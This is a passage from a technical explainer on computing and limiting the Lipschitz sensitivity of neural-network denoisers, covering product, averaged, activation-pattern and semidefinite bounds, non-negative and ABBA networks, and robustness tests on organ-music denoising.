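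Even for plain networks, the product bound is usually much too high. Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks, with 20 neurons per layer, to reproduce a smooth random function of two inputs. With only two inputs, a fine grid search finds the Lipschitz constant almost exactly. It was 6.6 for the four-layer network and 17.1 for the ten-layer one, while the product bound rose from 33 to 19,248. For a perturbation of size 0.01, the ten-layer network's output could change by at most about 0.17 according to the grid search, but by up to 192 according to the product bound.

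The product equals the network's actual sensitivity only if the direction each layer amplifies most is mapped onto the direction the next layer amplifies most. The activation functions between the layers can do little to align these directions.

### What ReLU does to a difference

A network with two neurons shows what the product bound misses. It computes the absolute value of a number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

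The first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the second is a row with entries 1 and 1. Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. Ignoring the activations and multiplying the two matrices first would give an invalid bound of 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, which would mean that the output never changes.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, get between these two numbers by splitting ReLU in half:

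ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|

The first half is a plain copy of the input, and the second half is nonexpansive. A network with one hidden layer is then the sum of two networks. One has no activations and a sensitivity of ½||W₂W₁||. In the other, the absolute value replaces ReLU, and its sensitivity is at most ½||W₂||·||W₁||. Together they give the averaged bound

L ≤ ½(||W₂W₁|| + ||W₂||·||W₁||)

For the absolute-value network this is ½(0 + 2) = 1, which is exact.

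With three weight matrices, the bound is

¼(||W₃W₂W₁|| + ||W₃W₂||·||W₁|| + ||W₃||·||W₂W₁|| + ||W₃||·||W₂||·||W₁||)

The formula has one term for every way of cutting the chain of matrices into blocks. Ten layers give 512 terms, but Combettes and Pesquet also provide a recursion that needs only the norms of the 55 possible blocks. The formula holds for every activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, including tanh. For an activation that can also fall with slope −1, such as the sine, there is no improvement over the product bound.

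One can do better by following each neuron separately. Suppose a neuron's input differs by a between two signals. Its output then differs by λa, where λ lies between 0 and 1, because ReLU never reverses a change and never enlarges it. If Λ₁ is the diagonal matrix of the λ's in the first hidden layer, Λ₂ the one for the second, and so on, two signals x and y produce outputs that differ by exactly

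WₘΛₘ₋₁ ⋯ W₂Λ₁W₁(x − y)

The largest possible norm of this product of matrices is therefore a Lipschitz bound. The norm is a convex function of each λ, so it reaches its maximum at one of the ends, and we only need to check the patterns in which each λ is 0 or 1, meaning each neuron is off or on. In the absolute-value network, the product is λ₁ − λ₂, whose absolute value is at most 1.

This on/off-pattern bound sounds like the definition of the exact constant, but it also counts patterns that no input can produce. Take the network

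ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

With both neurons on, the product of the matrices is 2, so the bound is 2. But the two neurons are never on together, and the true constant is 1.

To compare the bounds, Combettes and Pesquet generated 1,000 networks with random weights, 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. On average, the averaged bound was 0.67 times the product bound, and the on/off-pattern bound was 0.45 times the product bound. In the most favourable network, the on/off-pattern bound was 0.24 times the product bound. Neither the averaged bound nor the on/off-pattern bound can fall below ||W₃W₂W₁||, which was 0.37 times the product bound on average, so the on/off-pattern bound was near its lowest possible value. The true constant can be smaller than this norm. For example, the network that computes x has a constant of 1, but the norm of the product of its matrices is 2.

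Sixteen hidden neurons have 65,536 patterns, and each additional neuron doubles that number. Scaman and Virmaux had earlier proposed a version that needs less computation. It splits the network between neighbouring layers, finds the worst pattern for each hidden layer separately, and multiplies the results. For their ten-layer network, this lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, still about 144 times the true value. In wide layers, they replaced the full search with a step-by-step search for worse patterns. Where they could check, the result was within 1% of the maximum, but this search can miss the worst pattern, and the result is then too low to be a certificate.

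An idealized case shows how much one could hope to improve on the product bound. Suppose each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are unrelated in neighbouring layers. If the layers are wide, even the worst on/off pattern then carries only about 1/π of the stretched perturbation into the direction the next layer stretches most. With five weight matrices, the product bound would be about 100 times too high. Real layers are less extreme, and for convolutional networks trained to read handwritten digits, the improved bound was two to five times lower.

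### When all weights are non-negative

For one kind of network the difficulty disappears. Suppose that no weight is negative and that the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Combettes and Pesquet prove that

||WₘWₘ₋₁ ⋯ W₁||

the norm of the product of the weight matrices, is then itself a Lipschitz constant of the network in the sense that the output never changes by more than this factor. This is exactly the shortcut that failed for the absolute value, where one weight was −1.

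The proof compares the neurons' on/off patterns. Switching a neuron off removes terms from the sums that make up the overall matrix. If no term is negative, this can only lower the matrix's entries, and they stay non-negative, so the norm cannot rise. The norm is therefore largest when all neurons are on. For ReLU, the result is exact, because a large enough positive input turns on every neuron that depends on the input. Finding the exact value is NP-hard in general, but here it takes only a few matrix multiplications.

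Bounding two layers together can give a tighter limit than multiplying their norms. For example, take two layers that each work on two signals. The first has the weight matrix diag(2, 1), which doubles the first signal and leaves the second unchanged. The second has diag(1, 2), which doubles only the second signal. Each matrix has norm 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4. But the product of the matrices is diag(2, 2), which has norm 2, because each part of a perturbation is doubled only once.

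The condition also allows some negative weights. One may give each neuron a plus or minus sign, with the same sign for all inputs, and make a weight negative whenever it connects neurons with opposite signs. For networks with arbitrary weight signs, Combettes and Pesquet show that one can replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices and take the norm. This bound is always valid but can be loose. It is 2 for the absolute-value network, and it can exceed even the product bound when positive and negative weights largely cancel.

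The theorem can also fail if the activation doesn't act on each neuron separately. Combettes and Pesquet give a counterexample in which all weights are positive, but the activation mixes two neurons before and after applying tanh. The norm of the product of the matrices is about 54.7, yet the network enlarges one small perturbation 58.2 times. Applying the theorem to layers that sort or mix neurons can therefore produce a false certificate.

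Ordinary training rarely produces a network whose weights are all non-negative, so a designer who wants to use the theorem has to impose that condition during training. The condition also prevents the network from subtracting one reading from the next, which is the simplest way to detect change.

### Semidefinite programming

For networks with weights of both signs, the best-known method is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It uses the same fact about single neurons as the on/off-pattern bound, but without enumerating the patterns.

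The absolute-value network is small enough to do by hand. Let the input change by d. The first neuron's input then changes by d and the second's by −d. Call the changes of their outputs u and v, so the network's output changes by u + v. Since u is a fraction of d between 0 and 1, the product u(d − u) cannot be negative, and for the same reason neither can v(−d − v). Multiplying out confirms that

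d² − (u + v)² = (d − u + v)² + 2u(d − u) + 2v(−d − v)

Nothing on the right can be negative, so (u + v)² is at most d². This proves that the constant is at most 1.

The only clever step was choosing the two multipliers, both equal to 2. In a larger network there is one such product per neuron, and the task is to find non-negative multipliers for which

L²||change of input||² − ||change of output||² − (weighted sum of the products)

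is never negative, with L as small as possible. This expression is quadratic, and it is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. An optimisation problem with such a condition is a semidefinite program. These problems are convex, so standard software can find the best multipliers without getting stuck in a poor local solution.

The condition u(d − u) ≥ 0 allows exactly the same changes as a λ between 0 and 1, so the LipSDP bound is at least the on/off-pattern bound. It is also at most the product bound, because some choice of multipliers gives that bound. All the bounds can be worked out by hand for the small networks above.

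| Network | Product | Averaged | On/off patterns | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| diag(2, 1), ReLU, diag(1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All of these methods fail in the second row because none accounts for the fact that the two neurons read the same input and so can't both be on.

Fazlyab and colleagues tried to use connections between neurons in a third, more accurate variant of LipSDP, with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons. That variant is wrong. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with the network

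tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

whose steepest slope is about 0.93. The paired variant accepts any bound for it, however close to zero. The error lies in a claim about two neurons at once. Suppose the input of one ReLU neuron rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of another from 0 to 1. The first input rises more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises to 1. The method had assumed that this can't happen. The variants with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer are sound, and a certificate should name the variant behind it.

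In tests on digit classifiers with five hidden layers, the variant with one multiplier per neuron gave smaller upper bounds than the averaged bound and the method of Scaman and Virmaux. Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that the true constants were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower limit. This limit is valid if some input turns all neurons on, but it can fail otherwise, as the second row of the table shows.

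The drawback of LipSDP is computing time. On a nine-core machine, doubling a single hidden layer from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons raised the time from 82 to 735 seconds, a factor of nine. This fits the cubic growth that ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) give in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* for a closely related program. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 500 layers of 100 neurons in about twelve minutes by cutting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. Every cut brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. As ul Abdeen and colleagues show, if the network is cut between all layers, each small program returns the square of its layer's spectral norm, so the result is just the product bound.

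Newer methods avoid most of this loss. The large matrix in LipSDP has non-zero blocks only where neighbouring layers meet, so these methods can work through the network one layer at a time, passing a single summary matrix on to the next layer. ECLipsE, from 2024, solves a small semidefinite program at each step. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its memory use doesn't grow with the number of layers, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces these programs with a formula for reasonably good multipliers. Its bound is still valid, because any multipliers that meet the condition prove a valid bound, but it is usually higher.

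Two papers from 2025 extend this approach. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* derives bounds from exact solutions of a matrix inequality, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* offers an accurate version, a faster one and one that uses only explicit formulas. For a denoiser of moderate size, it seems sensible to compute the product bound first, since it takes very little computation, and to use a semidefinite method only if that bound is too high to be useful. It is hard to predict how much a semidefinite method would tighten the bound for a given denoiser, because the comparisons described here used random networks, small regression networks and classifiers.

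### One bound per sensor

A single constant can be meaningless when a network reads several kinds of sensor. Suppose a toy denoiser estimates a rotation rate as

0.9 × gyroscope reading + 0.3 × accelerometer reading

with the gyroscope in degrees per second and the accelerometer in metres per second squared. Its Lipschitz constant is √(0.9² + 0.3²), or about 0.95, so it looks nonexpansive. If the accelerometer instead reports multiples of the Earth's gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), the second weight has to be 2.94 for the denoiser to behave as before, and the constant becomes 3.1. The machine would fly exactly the same.

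*Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks* (Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by rescaling the input space, so that the analysis captures the influence of each input or group of inputs. One way to apply the idea is to divide each sensor's perturbation by the largest error expected from that sensor. If those errors are 2 degrees per second and 0.5 metres per second squared, the weights become 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, whatever the units. Gyroscope errors therefore matter twelve times as much as accelerometer errors.

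One can also give each sensor a constant of its own. If L₁ limits the effect of changing only the first sensor's readings, with the others fixed at any value, and L₂ does the same for the second, then

change of output ≤ L₁ × (change in sensor 1) + L₂ × (change in sensor 2)

because one can change the sensors one after the other and add up the effects. In the example, the output can be off by at most 1.8 + 0.15 = 1.95 degrees per second when both sensors err as much as expected. No new method is necessary to compute L₁. Fixing the other sensors only shifts the numbers that the first layer adds, so one keeps those columns of W₁ that belong to sensor 1, drops the rest, and applies any of the bounds above. This also gives an answer for a single fault. If the accelerometer fails and the gyroscope doesn't, only L₂ counts.

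When the input is a window of readings from one sensor and the manufacturer limits the error of each reading, one can convert a Euclidean bound by multiplying it by the square root of the number of readings, as Fazlyab and colleagues show. For 448 readings, this is the factor of 21 mentioned earlier. For a denoiser that returns only the newest reading, the converted bound would allow errors to grow up to 21-fold, although the output error is exactly the error of that reading. Combettes and Pesquet prove that their on/off-pattern bound and their theorem for non-negative weights also hold for other measures of size, so one can compute the norm directly in the measure that fits the sensor. For this denoiser, that gives the correct value, 1.

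### When a local bound is more useful

All the bounds so far are global. A local bound, which covers only a chosen range of inputs, can be lower because some neurons can't switch within that range.

Every global bound gave 2 for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). But if x is known to lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so only one activation pattern is possible, and it gives the exact value, 1. In a deeper network, one uses the range of the inputs to compute a range for the first layer's neurons, then uses that to compute a range for the second layer's, and so on. Each range limits how steep the activation function can be at that layer. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses this kind of local information.

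For smooth activations, a local bound can be much lower than the global one. The valve denoiser tanh(4y) has a global constant of 4, but its slope is at most about 0.06 for readings above 0.7. The lower bound no longer applies if the valve sticks halfway, so a local bound is most useful when something outside the network guarantees the range of readings.

Sensor readings are often confined to a known range. A sensor's electronics can output only values within fixed limits, and a designer can narrow the range by clipping the readings before they reach the denoiser. Clipping never moves two readings further apart, so a local bound for the range is also a global bound for the clipping step and the denoiser together, whatever the raw readings are. A narrower range usually gives a smaller upper bound, but it also hides more real movement, as happens when a gyroscope saturates.

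Measuring the network's slope at many recorded readings and taking the largest value does not guarantee an upper bound on its sensitivity, as Fazlyab and colleagues point out. In the ten-layer regression network, the steepest slope at the data points was 10.0, while the grid search found a slope of 17.1.

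## How do non-negative weights make a denoiser's sensitivity controllable?

With non-negative weights, a denoiser's Lipschitz bound is the norm of the product of its weight matrices. This norm is quick enough to compute during training that the designer can choose a limit first and train the network to stay below it. For most other networks, the designer can compute a bound only after training, when it may turn out too high to be useful.

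Researchers in Bucharest and Paris have built audio denoisers this way. They tested the denoisers on organ music with artificial noise, so the results are only indirect evidence about gyroscopes and other control sensors.

### Filters that change along the signal

Neacșu, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Signal Denoising Using a New Class of Robust Neural Networks*, introduced the adaptive convolutional network, or ACNN, which lies between a convolutional network and a fully connected one. A convolutional layer slides one short filter along the whole signal. With the filter (a, b, c) and a signal of five samples, its weight matrix is

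```
b c 0 0 0
a b c 0 0
0 a b c 0
0 0 a b c
0 0 0 a b
```

This matrix has only three free numbers, while a fully connected layer of the same size has 25. The ACNN keeps the zeros outside the band but lets all 13 numbers inside it vary independently. Each output still depends only on nearby inputs, but can have its own filter.

In the ACNN, "along the signal" means along the frequencies of a short piece of sound. The method first cuts the recording into 23-millisecond windows that overlap by half. A Fourier transform splits each window into 513 frequencies and gives each a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position within a cycle). The network receives the 513 noisy magnitudes and estimates the clean ones, so it can filter bass and treble differently. It has six layers with ReLU activations, and each weight matrix consists of several blocks, called channels, that each contain a band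 of weights.

Such a network can remove noise because its biases, the constants it adds, may still be negative. For example, the neuron ReLU(m − 0.2) sets every magnitude m below 0.2 to zero and reduces larger ones by 0.2. A good denoiser should leave every clean signal almost unchanged, but *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* (Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor, 2024) proves that if the biases are non-negative too, then under mild conditions the network returns only one signal unchanged.

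### An Adam step, then a projection

Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, sets out the training procedure. Each step begins with an ordinary update by Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to a weight w on a small batch of examples, Adam computes

- μ ← β₁μ + (1 − β₁)g
- ν ← β₂ν + (1 − β₂)g²
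- w ← w − γμ/(√ν + ε)

Here μ is a running average of the gradient and ν is a running average of its square. Dividing by √ν makes weights with small gradients change about as much per step as the others. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, γ is the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

After this update, some weights may be negative and the norm of the product may exceed the limit. The second half of the step therefore replaces the layer's matrix W with the nearest matrix that meets three conditions:

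- no entry is negative
- all entries outside the bands are zero
- ||A W B|| ≤ ϑ

Here B is the product of the matrices before this layer, A is the product of those after it, and ϑ is the chosen limit. Mathematicians call this replacement a projection.

The algorithm goes through the layers one at a time because, when all of them change together, averaging two permitted sets of weights can break the limit. If two layers have a single weight each and the limit on their product is 1, the pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) are both permitted, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), has a product of about 4.5. When the other layers are fixed, any weighted average of two permitted matrices is also permitted, which guarantees that there is exactly one nearest permitted matrix.

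Finding it still takes work, because correcting one violation can cause another. Suppose a layer has its own norm limit of 1, and an Adam update has produced the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose norm is 1.62. Reducing its largest singular value to 1 gives the rows (0.55, 0.72) and (0.72, −0.17). Setting the negative entry to zero then raises the norm to 1.05, above the limit again.

The exact projection therefore needs an iterative algorithm that computes all singular values in every round. Neacșu names the longer training time as one of the method's main limitations and offers faster approximations. If the norm still exceeds its limit by a small factor at the end, the designer can divide one layer's weights by that factor. Anyone can check the certificate by multiplying the final matrices and computing the norm of the product.

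This limits the product rather than each layer separately, which leaves the network more freedom for the same guarantee. Projection can also limit the sensitivity of networks with weights of both signs. *Lipschitz-Constrained Convolutional Layers Using Convex Projection* (Kumar and Chaudhury, 2024) applies it to convolutional layers intended for image denoisers.

### What the limit cost on organ music

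The data came from 100 recordings of exercises and songs, 77 minutes in all. Neacșu added white Gaussian noise at random signal-to-noise ratios between 5 and 30 decibels, and trained ACNNs with three limits and, apparently, two ways of dividing the matrices into channels. The noisy recordings had an average PSNR of 18.25 decibels, and a classical wavelet denoiser raised it to 20.66.

| PSNR after denoising (dB) | Limit 1 | Limit 5 | Limit 10 |
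|---|---|---|---|
| ACNN, first version | 24.27 | 29.03 | 33.76 |
| ACNN, second version | 25.87 | 30.63 | 36.02 |

With a limit of 1, both ACNNs did better than the wavelet denoiser and slightly better than a standard fully connected network with the same limit, which reached 23.38 dB. Raising the limit to 10 gained about ten decibels, but the certificate then allows a perturbation to grow up to tenfold.

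The thesis lists a mean squared error of 0.001 for the wavelet denoiser, which contradicts this ranking. That error corresponds to a PSNR of 30 decibels, well above the PSNR of the ACNNs with a limit of 1. The listed error is probably a misprint, because the wavelet denoiser's output correlated with the clean music only slightly better than the noisy recording did (0.80 against 0.76), while every ACNN reached at least 0.96.

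### Adding phase

Noise changes both the magnitude and the phase of each frequency, but the ACNN corrects only the magnitude. In *Design of Robust Complex-Valued Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022), Neacșu, Ciubotaru and colleagues therefore present RCFF-Net, whose inputs, weights and outputs are complex numbers. A complex number has both a magnitude and a phase, and multiplying it by a complex weight can change its phase.

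Rotation makes the sensitivity harder to compute. The on/off-pattern bound of a real-valued network involves a finite number of patterns. In a complex network, a neuron can also rotate the change, so there are infinitely many cases. Neacșu and colleagues avoid the search by proving that the bound θ lies between two norms:

||Wₘ ⋯ W₁|| ≤ θ ≤ || |Wₘ| ⋯ |W₁| ||

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its magnitude. They then restrict the phases of the weights until the two norms agree:

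- The first layer may rotate each input by its own angle.
- Each middle layer may rotate all its values by one common angle.
- The last layer may rotate each output by its own angle.
- Apart from these rotations, all weights are non-negative.

Rotating individual inputs or outputs doesn't change any lengths, and a rotation by one common angle can be moved past any matrix to the end of the product. The norms on the left and right therefore both equal the norm of the product of the non-negative matrices, so no search is needed. Training can use the same projection as before, applied here after a step of AdaMax, a variant of Adam.

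Two details matter for the certificate. RCFF-Net stores the real and imaginary parts of each number separately and, in the paper's description, processes them with two non-negative transforms. The formula covers this if both transforms use the same weights, since a non-negative weight multiplies both parts of a complex number alike. The activation function must also be nonexpansive for each complex number. One choice, CReLU, applies ReLU to the real and imaginary parts separately. Another, a "squashing" function, keeps the phase and changes the magnitude r to

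1.54 r²/(1 + r²)

The factor 1.54 makes the steepest slope 1. A magnitude of 1 becomes 0.77, but a magnitude of 0.1 shrinks to 0.015, so the function itself suppresses weak components, which are often noise.

### Clean and attacked recordings

Neacșu and colleagues trained five-layer RCFF-Nets on 67 minutes of the organ music and tested them on five minutes. They trained each version once without constraints and once with non-negative weights and a limit of 1, and then attacked the networks.

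Few attacks existed for networks that output numbers instead of categories, and none existed for complex-valued networks, so the researchers adapted the method of *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021). This method computes the network's Jacobian from its weights, then uses the Jacobian to find a perturbation that strongly changes the output. The attack barely altered the recordings, lowering their PSNR from 21.02 to 21.00 decibels.

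| Network | Proved limit | PSNR, noise only (dB) | PSNR, noise and attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fully connected network | – | 26.05 | 22.87 |
| RCFF-Net, CReLU, unconstrained | 335 | 30.00 | 23.62 |
| RCFF-Net, CReLU, constrained | 0.99 | 27.64 | 25.43 |
| RCFF-Net, squashing, unconstrained | 120 | 30.19 | 22.05 |
| RCFF-Net, squashing, constrained | 0.93 | 29.02 | 28.68 |
| ACNN | 1.00 | 26.24 | 25.43 |

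Without an attack, the constraints reduced denoising performance by 2.4 decibels with CReLU and 1.2 with squashing. Under attack, the constrained networks did better. The unconstrained squashing network finished only one decibel above the raw recording, losing nearly all the benefit of denoising, while the constrained one lost a third of a decibel. Neacșu later reported the same test for seven activation functions. Attacks reduced performance by 5.6 to 8.1 decibels in the unconstrained networks and by 0.3 to 2.2 in the constrained ones.

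By a rough estimate, the unconstrained CReLU network amplified the attack's perturbation by a factor of at least about four. If the perturbation was unrelated to the noise, the change in the recordings' mean squared error implies that it had about 1% of the noise's energy, or a typical size of 0.0095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical output error rose from 0.031 to 0.070, so the output must have changed by at least 0.039. The proved limit on amplification, 335, is so much higher that it is a poor guide to this network's real sensitivity, although a stronger attack might have been amplified more.

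For the constrained networks, the certificate rules out large amplification by any attack. This matters because gradient-based attacks can fail on activation functions that flatten out, such as the squashing function, and a network may then look more robust than it is.

How much performance the constrained networks lose under attack is less certain. For two of them, including the CReLU version, the published mean squared error improves slightly under attack while the PSNR worsens, by 1.4 and 2.2 decibels. Averaging decibel values can give a different trend from averaging errors, but one of the two columns is probably wrong. The columns agree for the unconstrained networks.

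The experiment also can't show how much the non-negative weights and the limit each contributed, because the constrained networks had both. The thesis reports attacks on the ACNN only with a limit of 1, so it is unknown whether a limit of 5 would have kept most of the robustness with less loss of performance.

The two sets of experiments are also hard to reconcile. An ACNN with a limit of 10, which corrects only magnitudes, improved its recordings by 17.8 decibels, while the best unconstrained RCFF-Net, which also corrects phases, improved its own recordings by 9.2. The two studies may have measured the error differently, for example on magnitudes in one and on whole waveforms in the other. The ten decibels that the ACNN gained from a looser limit are therefore an uncertain estimate of how much a limit of 1 worsens denoising in general.

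### What a network without negative weights cannot compute

When the input of a ReLU neuron rises, its output rises or stays the same. If the network's weights are non-negative, raising one of its inputs therefore can't lower any of its outputs. This means an ACNN can't reduce a weak frequency in response to a strong neighbouring one. A gyroscope denoiser with non-negative weights couldn't extrapolate from its readings either, since that requires subtracting one reading from another.

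ReLU also prevents the slope of each output from decreasing as an input rises. This suits magnitudes, where a denoiser should flatten small values and pass on large ones. It doesn't suit a sensor with false spikes, because the denoiser's output has to level off at high inputs to cut off implausibly high readings.

The restriction is severe for sensors whose readings can be positive or negative. A gyroscope denoiser should normally treat left and right turns alike, so that D(−y) = −D(y). If the slope of D never decreases as y rises, this symmetry implies that it never increases either, so the slope is constant and the denoiser is a linear filter with non-negative weights.

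Using a different activation function, such as tanh, or giving some neurons a negative sign avoids this second restriction. The theorem permits negative signs if the signs match throughout the network. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − y) returns y up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. It uses two negative weights, but their signs cancel, so the output never decreases as y increases. Neither change lets the network subtract one reading from another.

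Non-negative weights also guarantee that some worst perturbation has entries that all share the same sign. If P is the product of the weight matrices, replacing each entry of a perturbation with its absolute value never reduces the magnitude of any entry of P times that perturbation, because the terms no longer cancel. For a window of gyroscope readings, such a perturbation resembles a bias.

For convolutional networks, this makes the calculation short. Neacșu proves a formula that, if the layers skip no samples, requires only adding up the coefficients of each overall filter and taking the norm of the small matrix of sums, whatever the length of the signal. A single filter with coefficients 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has the sum 1, so it passes a constant bias unchanged and weakens every fluctuation. A sensitivity limit below 1 would weaken the bias, but it would also weaken the signal from a real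 steady turn.

### Getting subtraction back with paired blocks

ABBA networks, which Neacșu presents in the same thesis, can subtract although nearly all their weights are non-negative. The first layer passes on every signal twice, once as x and once as −x. To reproduce an ordinary layer with weight matrix W, one writes W = A − B, where A holds the positive weights and B the sizes of the negative ones. The new layer uses both blocks twice:

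```
A B
B A
```

The upper half of the result is Ax + B(−x) = Wx, and the lower half is Bx + A(−x) = −Wx, so the next layer again receives a signal and its negative. For example, to subtract a second reading from a first, W is (1, −1), so A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). The network adds the first reading to the negative of the second. Only the first layer, which makes the negative copy, and the last, which merges the two halves, need negative weights.

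The activation function must also be odd, meaning that negating its input negates its output. Tanh is odd, and others, such as the sigmoid, become odd after a shift that the biases can supply. ReLU cannot be made odd this way, so this method doesn't copy a ReLU network exactly. Neacșu nevertheless proves that non-negative ABBA networks are universal approximators, meaning that they can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired. In a related result, Neuman, Dold and Petersen (2025), in *Stable learning using spiking neural networks equipped with affine encoders and decoders*, find that networks whose neurons communicate in pulses can still represent a wide range of functions with positive weights when the layers at both ends are less restricted.

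The thesis compares the accuracy of three kinds of network on images of handwritten digits, clothes, hand gestures and faces.

| Accuracy (%) | Non-negative | ABBA | Weights of both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 94.95 | 98.33 | 98.35 |
| Digits, convolutional | 93.27 | 98.70 | 98.68 |
| Clothes, fully connected | 84.56 | 90.02 | 90.00 |
| Clothes, convolutional | 83.09 | 90.17 | 90.20 |
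| Hand gestures, convolutional | 67.30 | 99.08 | 98.86 |
| Faces, convolutional | 61.04 | 90.21 | 90.17 |

Purely non-negative networks did poorly on the harder images. On the faces, they chose correctly between two possible answers just 61% of the time. ABBA networks matched ordinary ones in every test. *ABBA neural networks*, a summary by co-author Vlad Vasilescu, adds that ABBA networks trained with a limit withstood large perturbations better than networks trained on standard attacks.

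The sensitivity of an ABBA network is also easy to limit during training. Its upper bound is the norm of the product of the middle layers' A + B matrices, multiplied by the norms of the first and last layers. If the ABBA network reproduces a network with weights of both signs, each A + B contains the absolute values of the original weights. The bound then equals the norm of the product of these absolute-value matrices, which can overestimate the sensitivity. It was 2 for the absolute-value network, although that network amplifies nothing.

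No ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent |x| with an absolute-weight bound below 2. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and each neuron can change it by at most the size of the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. The absolute-weight bound is the sum of these sizes, so it must be at least 2, and a limit of 1 would rule out |x|. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves a similar result for bounds that multiply the layers. The bound for |x| is again at least 2, and the bounds are worse for functions with more bends.

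The ABBA experiments were all on classification. Neacșu leaves tasks with numerical outputs, which include denoising, to future work and expects that the Lipschitz constant may be harder to control in them. She also notes that the additional weights could become a problem in deep networks.

### From the spectrum back to the waveform

The sensitivity limits for ACNN and RCFF-Net apply only to the network, which processes the spectrum of one window at a time. Users hear the waveform, so the guarantee must also hold when the steps before and after the network are included. RCFF-Net's guarantee still holds with a somewhat higher limit, but ACNN's does not.

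Limiting the sensitivity of the ACNN's output magnitudes does not limit the sensitivity of the waveform, because the inverse transform also needs phases, which the ACNN does not return. These are usually taken from the noisy recording, and presumably are here too. Suppose that a network with a sensitivity limit of 1 moves energy from a neighbouring frequency and so returns a magnitude of 1 where the noisy input had a magnitude of only 0.01. A perturbation of size 0.02 can reverse the phase of the weak input, which changes the output from +1 to −1. This change is a hundred times the size of the perturbation, and the factor grows without bound as the input gets weaker.

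There is a simple condition under which it does. For two complex numbers with magnitudes a and b whose phases differ by φ, the squared distance is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − cos φ)

If the network never returns a magnitude larger than the one it received at the same frequency, the second term can't grow. The limit of 1 on the magnitudes' sensitivity ensures that the sum of the first terms over all frequencies can't grow, so the whole step is nonexpansive. A designer could enforce the condition by replacing each output magnitude with the input magnitude whenever the input is smaller, but this can raise the sensitivity limit for the magnitudes, and therefore for the whole step, from 1 to √2.

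Noisy phases also limit how much noise the ACNN can remove. At a frequency where the music is much louder than the noise, about half of the noise energy changes the magnitude and half changes the phase. Even if the ACNN recovered the magnitudes perfectly, the phase noise would remain. This limit may matter little for organ music, which concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, but it could matter more for a sensor signal with sudden movements.

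RCFF-Net estimates the phases itself, so its limit covers the complete spectrum of a window. A limit for the whole denoiser must also account for the transforms between waveform and spectrum. Each window of the real-valued signal has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, but the network receives only 513 because the others are mirror images. Restoring them in the inverse transform can enlarge a change by up to √2. Adding the overlapping windows together can enlarge it by up to another factor of √2, while the initial windowing enlarges nothing. A network with a limit of 0.99 therefore gives a waveform denoiser with a proved limit of about 2.

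A designer can remove both factors. Multiplying the mirrored coefficients by √2 before the network gives the half spectrum the same Euclidean norm as the full one, and dividing them by √2 afterwards undoes the scaling. The designer can also apply the square root of the original window before the transform and again after its inverse. The squares of the overlapping windows then add up to 1 at every sample, so neither windowing step can enlarge a perturbation.

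*Trainable signal encoders that are robust against noise* addresses the same problem in audio networks that learn their own filters instead of using the Fourier transform. Its training method keeps the filters close to a form that is optimally robust to noise. In that form, applying the same filters in reverse recovers the signal exactly. Keeping the filters close to this form made a decisive difference in a denoising test with noise in both the signal and its encoded form.

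For a control sensor, the windows would also add delay, because the denoiser has to wait up to 23 milliseconds for a window to fill. A non-negative or ABBA network could instead work directly on the latest readings, and its certificate would then apply to the sensor signal without conversion. But the organ experiments don't show how well such a network would remove a gyroscope's noise.

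## Which other designs keep a denoiser's sensitivity limited?

Non-negative weights make a limit easy to compute but stop the network from subtracting one reading from another. Most other designs allow weights of both signs and hold the spectral norm of every layer to 1, so the product bound is also 1. Multiplying the network's output by 2 gives a limit of 2.

### Three ways to hold a layer to its limit

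One way is to add a penalty to the training error. For each weight matrix W, the penalty is

(β/2) ||WᵀW − I||²

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, I is the identity matrix, and the bars here mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when all singular values of W are 1. A square matrix with this property is called orthogonal, and it preserves the length of every vector.

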